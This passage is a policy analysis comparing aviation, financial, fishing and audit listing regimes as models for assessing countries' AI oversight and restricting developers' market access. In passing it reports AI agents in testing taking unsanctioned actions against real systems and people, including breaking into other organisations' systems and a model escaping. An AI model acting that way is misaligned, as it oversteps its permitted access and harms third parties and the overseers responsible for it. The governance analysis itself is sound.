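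In November 2026 the EU Air Safety List covered 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) announced a ban on Air Tanzania alone, over concerns about that airline's safety. Six months later the Commission banned every Tanzanian airline, blaming the country's supervision.

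A well-run airline has only a few ways around a country-wide ban. It can sometimes hire an approved airline's aircraft and crew. The Commission can also make exceptions, as it has for two Angolan operators, including the flag carrier TAAG. A banned airline may also ask the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, for the authorisation that every foreign airline needs. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19554* (2023), however, the agency cannot grant it until the Commission lifts the ban, and must consult the Commission before processing the application if the ban is due to poor state oversight.

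### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the list

European experts spent five days in Kyrgyzstan in September 2006 and found that the aviation authority could not enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but operated from elsewhere. The European Commission banned every Kyrgyz-certified airline in October 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) describes the lifting of the ban.

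Kyrgyzstan revised its Air Code and reassessed all its airlines between December 2025 and February 2026. The number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight. An EU team visited in March to see how the new law worked in practice, and made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. By May the authority had dealt with 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations, which the Commission considered sufficient. The country must still report before each meeting of the EU committee, and European inspectors are to prioritize checking Kyrgyz aircraft when they land.

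The loss of 13 certificates is good evidence of real change, because a regulator that only wanted to look strict would have had little reason to put so many of its own airlines out of business. The evidence that the ban caused the change is weaker. The 2016 audit that led to foreign help still found a safety problem ten years into the ban. Kyrgyz airlines also had few European routes to lose, and even now the first planned flights to Germany depend on aircraft due in March 2027.

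The EU banned Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and fully lifted the ban in 2018. By then, ICAO had raised the country's safety rank from 151st to 55th among member countries, with a compliance level of 81.15 per cent, according to Airport Technology. ICAO's audits are evidence of improvement that did not come from the European Commission itself. But the United States had also downgraded Indonesia in 2007, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the EU ban, and nobody knows how fast Indonesia would have improved without either action.

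The European Commission has always been confident that its Air Safety List works. Its staff called the list a "strong incentive" for airlines and authorities, and described every ban as temporary (European Commission, 2009). The list probably also harms listed airlines beyond Europe's airports. Only 8 per cent of Europeans in a survey said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). But these are stated intentions, and only 12 per cent check the list before they fly.

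### How the United States rates aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign aviation authorities and leaves them to assess their own airlines. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* gives two ratings. Category 1 is for countries that oversee their airlines in line with International Civil Aviation Organization standards, and Category 2 is for countries that do not, for example because they lack the necessary laws. The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flights with US airlines. According to FAA guidance, the usual aviation agreement requires the US government to consult the other country before acting on a bad result, unless the danger is urgent.

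The FAA penalizes countries with weak supervision by freezing their airlines' service to the United States. When it downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, the country's airlines could continue their existing US flights but not add new ones. FAA inspectors had visited in October 2018 and discussed their findings with the Costa Rican authority the following February. India's downgrade in 2014 followed years of talks. It froze routes and aircraft, and it also stopped US airlines from selling seats on Indian carriers' flights under their own flight numbers, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. A freeze mainly hurts airlines that are trying to grow.

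The FAA's first assessments found problems in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, and by 2022 about 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The agency presents this as broad evidence that the programme works. However, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), the agency stopped rating countries in 2013 if their airlines had not flown to the United States or shared flights with US airlines for four years and it had no significant contact with their authorities.

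Dropping countries that give up their American routes could raise the FAA's pass rate without making anyone safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FAA rates 30 countries and 20 fail. Twelve of the 20 then improve, and six others give up their American routes and leave the list. The FAA now rates 24 countries, of which 22 pass, or 92 per cent, even though eight of the 20 failing authorities never improved. The real share that improved is unknown, so the FAA's figures are consistent with a large effect but do not measure it.

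### From peer review to the grey list

FATF's standards cover money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. More than 200 jurisdictions belong to its network, and they review one another. A country with serious weaknesses goes through these steps:

1. Reviewers from other governments and international bodies assess the country's laws and how well they work, and FATF or a regional body adopts their report.
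2. The government gets time to act on the report. Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina each had between 17 and 20 months before FATF listed them in 2026.
3. If serious weaknesses remain, the government makes a political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list.
4. The government reports its progress. FATF publishes what is left to do, in some detail. Angola, for example, still has to show that it can investigate and prosecute terrorist financing.
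5. Once FATF considers the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms have begun, that they are likely to last, and that the government still supports them.
6. After a successful visit, FATF removes the country, which continues to work with its regional body.

Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on FATF's grey list. FATF listed it in October 2024, found in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and removed it on 30 October 2026 after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The reforms included stronger supervision of banks and more prosecutions.

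The list changes often. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions as of June, after FATF (2026) added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18.

Countries that miss their deadlines seldom face anything worse than staying on the grey list. Every deadline in Haiti's and Cameroon's plans has passed, yet FATF (2026) only encouraged both to continue. It was firmer with Vietnam. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF will consider unspecified "next steps" if Vietnam doesn't make tangible progress by February 2027. The black list, for the most serious cases, contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against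 Iran and North Korea, and to examine business with Myanmar more closely.

FATF does not call for penalties against grey-listed countries or extra checks on customers from those countries, and it says its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. US law does not require banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to a listed country. But banks decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and some add checks that make payments slower and more expensive.

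### What grey-listing costs a country

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the damage from gray-listing. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to test whether a country received a different amount of foreign capital while it was on the list. Because interest rates, growth, political instability and many other factors also affect investment, they used a machine-learning method to select which of a large set of such factors to control for.

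Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. For an economy that produces $50 billion a year, this would be $3.8 billion. Foreign direct investment was lower by 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 per cent. These add up to 9.5 per cent rather than 7.6 because each effect was estimated separately.

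That is a very large effect for a list with no formal penalty, but its exact size is doubtful. FATF does not choose countries at random. A government in trouble may both neglect financial enforcement and frighten investors, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of that trouble from the effect of being listed. The average may also hide big differences between countries with many foreign investors and those with hardly any. Because the study measured only money, it cannot show that losing capital made any regulator work harder. It does support the first half of the argument for listing, that a public judgment about supervision can cost a country money even if nobody orders a boycott.

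### Yellow and red cards for fishing countries

The EU's fishing rules combine a warning with a trade ban. Under Regulation 1005/2008, fish caught at sea can enter the EU only with a certificate, validated by the vessel's flag country, that the catch was legal. The certificate provides little assurance if that country does not monitor its fleet, so the Commission can identify a country as "non-cooperating" if it fails to meet its international duties to stop illegal fishing, whether by its vessels, in its waters and ports, or in its fish trade.

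The Commission begins with talks. If they fail, it issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and proposes corrections. A yellow card carries no trade penalty. The Commission withdraws the warning if the country reforms. Otherwise, it issues a red card and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, puts the country on a list. The EU then bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels. To get off the list, the country must show that it has corrected the failings and taken steps that can produce lasting improvement. The regulation also requires the Commission to take account of developing countries' limited means.

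The European Commission gave Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, a yellow card on 21 April 2015. Thailand rewrote its fisheries law, required tracking devices on larger commercial boats, set up centres to inspect vessels as they left and entered port, and raised its penalties. The Commission withdrew the warning on 8 January 2019. Thailand made these changes under the threat of a ban, without ever receiving a red card. But the United States and Europe were also pressing it over forced labour on fishing boats, so the EU's warning cannot explain all of the change.

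### Opening China's audit files

In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies on US stock exchanges. Foreign audit firms must accept inspections too. For years, China refused to let the board freely inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies could therefore sell shares to Americans while nobody in the United States could check their auditors' work. In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented much of its sales.

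Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. The act applies when a foreign authority's position prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor. After three consecutive years without inspection, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had to ban trading in the company's shares. A company could comply with every American rule and still lose its listing because of a decision by Beijing. Some companies tried to avoid this by switching to an auditor outside China, as the drugmaker BeiGene did.

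The PCAOB made its formal finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, under which it would choose the firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. To test the agreement, the board sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they examined eight audits by two firms. Only after that, in December 2022, did it withdraw its finding.

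The board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected, and in November 2023 it announced fines totaling $7.9 million against three Chinese firms. But two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The United States gained access to the auditors of the companies that stayed, but not to those of the companies that left, which may have included some of the most sensitive.

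Even after China gave way, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two at the end of December 2022. The board can make a new finding at any time if China obstructs it again, but had not done so by the end of 2024. In May 2025, two Republican members of Congress asked the SEC to remove 25 Chinese companies from US exchanges because of alleged links to China's military. Their removal would in effect be a headquarters-based restriction, and better access for inspectors would not lift it.

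### Comparing the procedures

| | EU air safety list | US aviation ratings | FATF grey list | EU fishing cards | US audit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Authority cannot or will not oversee its airlines | Authority falls short of ICAO standards | Weak controls on illicit finance | Failure to stop illegal fishing | Foreign authority blocks inspections |
| Assessor | Commission, with member states' experts | FAA | Reviewers from other governments and international bodies | Commission, then the Council for a listing | PCAOB |
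| Steps | Evidence, hearing, committee opinion | Assessment, consultation, rating | Peer review, time to reform, action plan | Talks, yellow card, red card | Finding, then two years without inspection (first three) |
| Consequence | Airlines cannot fly in the EU | No new routes or shared flights | Closer monitoring, and often caution from banks | Import ban after a red card | Ban on trading the company's shares |
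| Way off | Proof of lasting correction, often with a visit | A new assessment | Completed plan and a visit | Proof of correction | Full access in practice |
| Result | Kyrgyzstan cleared after almost 20 years | 90% of rated countries passing by 2022 | Six countries removed in 2026 | Thailand cleared in under four years | Inspections within two years of the law |

The audit law is the closest precedent for withdrawing access to AI infrastructure from developers whose government will not cooperate with foreign regulators. The other precedents also cover governments that refuse to cooperate, but group them with governments that lack the capacity to supervise.

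### When pressure produced cooperation

China gave way within two years and Kyrgyzstan took almost twenty, though China is far better able to resist foreign demands. One likely reason is that China only had to let inspectors in, which its government could decide to do in a week, while Kyrgyzstan had to rewrite a law, train staff and reassess an industry.

These countries also had very different amounts to lose. Well over 100 Chinese companies faced removal from the world's largest stock market on a predictable date. Thailand risked a large export trade. Kyrgyzstan's airlines had little European business and could keep flying elsewhere. Not every country follows the EU's bans, and South Africa did not follow the one on Tanzanian airlines. The Citizen's *Tanzania Airlines blacklisted by EU, but safe in South African skies* reports that South Africa's regulator said it had no safety concerns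 about Air Tanzania's flights there.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has faced two of these procedures, with different results. It left FATF's grey list in October 2026, four years after making its commitment, but the EU still bans all its airlines. Since the same state faced both procedures, general willingness to reform cannot explain the difference. Perhaps finance had priority, since every importer in the country needs a bank that foreign banks will deal with, while travellers can still fly to Europe on approved airlines. FATF also gave the government a public list of tasks. The EU offers technical assistance to banned countries, so a lack of help is probably not the whole explanation.

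Pressure has the least effect where a government has no means to respond. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the assessed results in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF has agreed to tailor its assessments for such countries so they can focus on the reforms that matter most.

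### Reforms that exist on paper

A government under pressure can pass a law in a few months and then not apply it, and all these procedures have had to guard against that. FATF scores effectiveness separately from legislation and visits a country before removing it from its list. The EU's criteria for lifting an airline ban require verifiable evidence that inspectors carry out surveillance. Both checks are short, though, and officials who know the dates can prepare. The EU team spent five days in Kyrgyzstan.

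Countries can slip back after they come off a list. The European Commission withdrew its yellow cards over fishing from Panama in 2014 and Ghana in 2015, then issued new ones to Panama in 2019 and Ghana in 2021. In Thailand, the lower house of parliament voted in December 2024 to relax some of the controls introduced under EU pressure, despite objections from conservation and labour groups. Once a country is off the list, its fishing industry can still lobby against the rules, and the threat of a ban is more distant.

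Good ratings can also go out of date. Costa Rica received Category 1 status in 1996, and the FAA did not change it until 2019. When a list records only failures, outsiders can learn little from it about how recently anyone checked the other countries.

The PCAOB had the best protection against compliance that exists only on paper because its own staff read the audit files. China gave foreign inspectors access, but nothing in the agreement required its own regulator to supervise auditors any better. The case is therefore strong evidence that threatening a country's market access can make it share information, but much weaker evidence that the threat can improve the home regulator.

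### Political selection

Africa has 12 of the 16 countries under the EU's country-wide airline bans. African aviation experts have accused Europe of using the list to win routes for its own airlines, according to MyJoyOnline. European airlines may benefit, but that doesn't show that the Commission picks countries for that reason. A report summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) found that countries failing to implement more than three-quarters of ICAO's standards typically had their airlines banned. This agreement with outside audits makes favouritism less likely for the countries with the worst records, but it is weaker evidence about borderline countries, where officials have more discretion. The Commission's survey found that 75 per cent of Europeans trust it to leave politics and economics out of the list, but the survey didn't include people in affected countries such as Tanzania.

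Politics at FATF is better documented. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. Pakistan had real deficiencies, and one member cannot list a country alone, so his remark is better evidence of lobbying than of a false result. FATF has also treated Russia unusually. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands, but Russia is on neither list. FATF may have been right to keep the war separate from its judgment of financial controls, but it may also have been unwilling to list a large economy that some of its members still trade with.

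Unfair omissions are harder to prove than unfair listings. The EU has given yellow cards to Thailand, South Korea and Taiwan, but by the end of 2024 it had never given one to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. Campaigners have long pointed this out. The Commission does not publish its reasons for not giving a country a card, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found China's controls adequate or considered the trade too important to threaten.

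The US audit law sets the same condition for every country. Belgium was also closed to the board's inspectors until it signed an agreement in 2021, so its companies could in principle have faced the same ban. Congress plainly had China in mind, however, because the law also makes some of the affected companies name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. The law worked despite this political motive, perhaps because the condition was clear and the board lifted its finding when China met it.

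FATF reviews its most powerful members as well as its weakest. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency of company ownership, but the overall result was not bad enough for FATF to list the country. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December.

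## How a country's AI oversight could be assessed and listed

Aviation inspectors can assess a national authority against standards that almost every government has accepted. AI has no equivalent standards, so a host state that wanted to list countries would have to decide what counts as adequate supervision and what evidence would prove it.

Researchers have begun to grade AI policy for other purposes. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score official documents from seven countries and the EU, and tie each score to the provision that supports it. They do not try to measure enforcement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, covers 24 countries. It treats a measure as implemented only if there is a record of action since January 2024,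 such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise.

Neither work recommends restricting access, and the World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat its results as a ranking. No government or research group has proposed the full test described below. Its rules of evidence come from these two works, and its criteria come mostly from what Australia lacked after the Medicare breach.

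### Five criteria and their evidence

| Criterion | Evidence on paper | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate over developers | A binding law in force that covers models before release | The regulator has applied it to a developer's internal work |
| Power to obtain information | A duty to hand over records, with penalties for refusing or lying | Developers have answered demands, and officials have checked the answers against other evidence |
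| Technical capacity | A budget and posts for engineers | Staff have tested advanced models or searched training logs |
| Record of enforcement | Penalties large enough to matter | Completed cases that changed a developer's conduct, including a leading domestic one |
| Timely cooperation with foreign authorities | A named contact with legal authority to share evidence | Dated requests and replies, and unprompted warnings to affected countries |

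A country could score from 0 to 3 on each criterion. It would get 0 for having nothing in place, 1 for a draft law or voluntary commitment, 2 for binding rules or a working body with few results so far, and 3 for rules or a body in regular use with documented results. A law by itself could therefore earn at most 2.

Documents alone are an unreliable guide to a country's oversight, because a strict law may go unused and guidance with no legal force may work well. A Japanese expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies choose to submit. Yet in ten evaluation runs it recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Britain could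 reasonably score 3 for technical capacity and only 1 for its mandate.

An assessor who finds no evidence of an oversight arrangement should ask the government about it before giving a 0. The World Internet Conference records "No" when its researchers find nothing in the listed sources, though it accepts that the arrangement may still exist. That rule is sensible for a survey, but in an assessment that could lead to a country losing market access, it would punish governments for poor websites or for documents the assessors could not read.

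### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* shows how many countries could pass such a test on paper. In June and July 2026, five researchers examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no developer of frontier models. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, not summaries. They used an eight-step test to identify documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular dangers, and 101 qualified. The researchers then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

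Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 40 place the duty on a provider of AI and 43 on an organisation that uses it, but only six are in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out a test, and only two apply to the model's builder. One of these is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's AI Framework Act. The paper's abstract lists only the EU's, so South Korea's inclusion is somewhat doubtful. Most of the 136 provisions rely on companies to assess themselves. Ninety prohibitions apply to a use of AI, and only 24 apply to what a model can do.

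These findings allow a rough count of how many jurisdictions would fail a strict test.

| Binding duty on model developers | Who has it | How many of 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | EU, France, Germany, South Korea | 16 |
| Test the model and report serious incidents | EU, France, Germany | 17 |

France and Germany pass because EU law applies there directly. South Korea fails in the second row because its only duty to report incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. So 17 of the 20 countries would fail before anyone assessed what their regulators had achieved.

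That number makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers chose places without frontier developers, such as Peru. A list should cover only countries that are home to a developer above a certain size. At the size used in the study, 10²⁶ training operations, none of the twenty would need assessing. A lower threshold could bring in France, home of Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere. France would then pass on paper because of EU law, while Canada would fail.

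The study has two other limits as a guide to listing countries. Its categories come partly from the EU's own law, which helps the EU come out ahead, and it records a regulator's legal powers but not its staff or budget. The World Internet Conference's results usefully supplement the study on cooperation between countries. Only 6 of its 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and 7 had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. Sixteen had them for setting standards, so countries seem to find this much easier than telling each other about accidents.

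### A minimum score or a total

After scoring a country on all five criteria, an assessor would still need a rule for deciding whether it failed. One rule would require a score of at least 1 on every criterion, and another would require a total of at least 9 out of 15. The table applies both rules to three fictional countries.

| | Arland | Brevia | Castria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
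| Power to obtain information | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical capacity | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record of enforcement | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperation with foreign authorities | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** | **6** |
| At least 1 on every criterion | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Total of at least 9 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |

Arland has an excellent regulator that never answers foreign governments. Its total is the highest of the three, but a country in Australia's position would learn nothing from Arland's regulator. Brevia's regulator is mediocre at most things but does reply. The total puts Brevia on the list and leaves Arland off, although a host state that needs to know what happened in a foreign laboratory would want the reverse.

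A minimum is the better rule because the criteria depend on one another. Officials cannot share evidence that they had no power to obtain, and good engineers are of little use to a foreign victim if the law forbids them to talk. The assessor should also publish all five scores, because a total would hide which remedy a country needs. Arland could correct its failing with a political decision, while Castria has to recruit engineers. The World Internet Conference likewise never combines its tiers into a score for the whole country.

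A minimum score can make a country's listing depend on a single judgment. One more point for cooperation would remove Arland from the list, and one more for capacity would remove Castria. Totals have the same weakness, because one more point on any criterion would clear Brevia. Raising the minimum to 2 would list all three countries.

### Testing the criteria on the EU, the United States and China

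A strict test might require a score of at least 2 on every criterion. The table lists the main evidence on the three largest AI powers as of early December 2026.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | AI Act, though lawyers dispute how it applies to models in testing | Voluntary federal accord; binding law in California | Binding rules for services offered to the public in mainland China |
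| Information | Formal requests, backed by fines | Federal and Californian subpoenas | Providers must explain their data and algorithms to inspectors |
| Capacity | AI Office, scientific panel and outside contractors | Federal centre that tests models | Research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that publish safety tests and risk frameworks |
| Enforcement | Requests for information; no fines | State lawsuits, still undecided | Removal of products that broke registration or content rules |
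| Cooperation | No documented test in an AI incident | A legal route for some cases, with no documented use in an AI incident | Companies need approval to give foreign law enforcers data stored in China |

The EU has the clearest mandate, but it is uncertain whether that mandate covers cases like the Medicare breach. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still in testing when they broke into other organisations' systems, and some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, if a European laboratory's experimental agent broke into an Australian government website without affecting the EU market, the incident could fall outside the Act.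 Australia would then get no more help from the EU than it got from the US government.

The EU's information powers have produced only incomplete answers. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies in December or January.

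The EU would probably score 2 on the first four criteria. But its best-documented enforcement has been against American companies, so assessors should consider whether it would be as firm with a European developer such as Mistral.

### Would a strict test list the United States?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, so a foreign regulator would see their findings only if the company chose to share them. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’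 AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Because the accord is voluntary, it scores 1 for legal mandate.

California's SB 53 counts for more because it is binding. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and includes duties concerning "critical safety incidents". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites research that found gaps in the law, including no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. The Medicare breach, whose impact Services Australia rated "low", might well have been too small to count. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

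Laws in New York and Illinois would help a foreign government less than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so New York and Illinois, much like host states, have many users but neither company's headquarters to inspect. New York's law, the RAISE Act, also does not take effect until January 2027.

California has also used its powers against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on the day of the accord (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued it over the Hugging Face attack, asking a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles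 it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it is better evidence of a capable prosecutor than of a working AI statute. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, although a court could count many more. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the penalty. Bonta, like Virkkunen, does not yet have the whole record. The complaint states that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them.

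The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to share evidence with foreign law enforcers and investigate on their behalf, mainly in cases of consumer deception and similar practices. It is unclear whether a break-in by an experimental agent would qualify, but Australia could ask the FTC.

Whether the United States would be listed depends mainly on whether state law counts. On federal measures alone, it would fail on mandate and be listed. The World Internet Conference allows state rules to count and notes where they apply. That seems right, because a foreign regulator needs an American authority with power over the laboratory, and it hardly matters whether that authority is state or federal. If California's rules counted and the assessor accepted the FTC's powers as a working route for cooperation, the United States would narrowly pass. That pass would be fragile, because Congress could override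 state law and the FTC's powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them. If the test required completed cases, both the United States and the EU would fail.

### A strong regulator with a narrow remit

China looks more like Arland. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspectors, who can ask about training data and algorithms. But the measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company develops without offering them there. They might therefore not cover a Chinese developer that served only foreigners, or an internal experiment like OpenAI's. General cybersecurity law would still apply in both cases.

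Cooperation is the bigger problem. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. Other governments restrict such transfers too, so the score depends largely on how often and how quickly China grants approval. Without evidence that it does, China would score at most 1 and go on a strict list. China agreed in 2022 to open audit files, which is a good reason to make a formal request before listing it.

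### From notice to delisting

Australia and other host states could combine the best parts of the aviation and finance procedures. The design below is again a synthesis, and its time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The host state publishes its criteria and sends the other government its evidence for each low score | Secret or shifting reasons |
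| Reply | The government has 60 days to correct errors and supply records, in confidence if necessary | Mistaking an unpublished arrangement for a missing one |
| Independent assessment | Experts from outside both governments check the evidence and interview the regulator | Protectionism, and leniency towards allies |
| Correction | The government gets six months to start cooperating, or up to two years to build a regulator | Punishing a country for lacking means |
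| Graduated measures | Its developers face extra reporting first, then a ban on new contracts, and exclusion last | Unnecessary harm to users |
| Appeal | A court can overturn the findings or the measures | Mistakes and abuse of power |
| Delisting | The assessors review the case every year and remove a country that meets the published criteria | Permanent listing, or bargaining over unrelated matters |
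| Emergency route | The host state can suspend one dangerous service for 30 days, with written reasons | Serious harm while the normal procedure runs |
| Company exemption | A developer accepts direct inspection and keeps its access | Shutting out careful developers |

The assessors could test cooperation with little effort by sending a trial request. The host state would ask the home regulator about an incident for which the host already held server logs, then record how long the reply took and whether it matched the logs. Services Australia could have done this with the portal breach. A trial request would also show how the authorities respond in cases such as the American one, where this is unknown because no foreign government is known to have asked.

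Independent assessors may be hard to find. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's work include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, whose home state would be among the first considered for any list. One of the two leaders of that work, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification plan by Trager and colleagues and chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These overlaps are not improper, since few people know the subject well, but an official list would need strict rules about who may judge whom. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests relying on accredited third parties and extending to AI the international networks through which countries already recognise one another's certificates and laboratory tests. Those networks check products and management systems, so they would need new methods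 to assess a government.

The emergency route is the easiest step to abuse, as the unexplained American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June suggests. Emergency measures should therefore apply to a particular service that is causing or about to cause serious harm, and should lapse after 30 days unless the independent assessors agree to extend them. A weak home regulator is a long-standing problem, so it could almost never justify an emergency measure by itself.

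### Exempting a company that accepts inspection

To qualify for an exemption, a developer would have to let the host state's inspectors search its training and incident records and test its unreleased models. It would also have to report incidents within 48 hours and pay for the inspections. Belfield suggests a similar condition for home states, which would authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if they submit to oversight. Under the exemption, the inspectors would come from abroad, and the developer would lose the exemption as soon as it refused a search.

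A developer's home government can still prevent it from qualifying for the exemption. A Chinese developer, for example, might be willing to open its records but fail to get approval to send them abroad. Keeping copies in the host state would help only if the Chinese government allowed that too. The exemption may therefore be hardest to get in countries that fail on cooperation, even though careful developers there need it most.

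Exemptions would also reduce the pressure on the home state to improve its regulator. In the invented example, country B would have no financial reason to do so if exempt companies made more than 42 of the 50 in sales at stake. The host state might accept this, because its own inspectors would see the records of the companies that sell most to its people. But they would not see the records of a laboratory that sold little abroad, since it would have no reason to apply for an exemption.

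## Whether governments have the legal power to cut off a software service

Listing a country as badly supervised has no effect on its developers unless a host state can lawfully order someone to stop dealing with them. Governments have cut off foreign software before, usually by giving orders to companies they already regulate, such as chip suppliers, app stores and hosting firms. But legislators wrote the laws behind those orders with military rivals, espionage and war in mind. It is uncertain how far these laws cover a careless AI developer in a friendly country.

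### Why renting a computer may not be an export

US export law covers goods, software and technology (the information needed to develop, make or use an item). A company exports these when it sends them abroad. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in California also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export to the colleague's country.

Computing services fit neither description well. When the developer in country B rents chips from the data centre in C, the chips stay in C. The developer uploads its own code and data and gets back its own results. The accountant in A, who uses the model through an API, receives an answer but no copy of the model.

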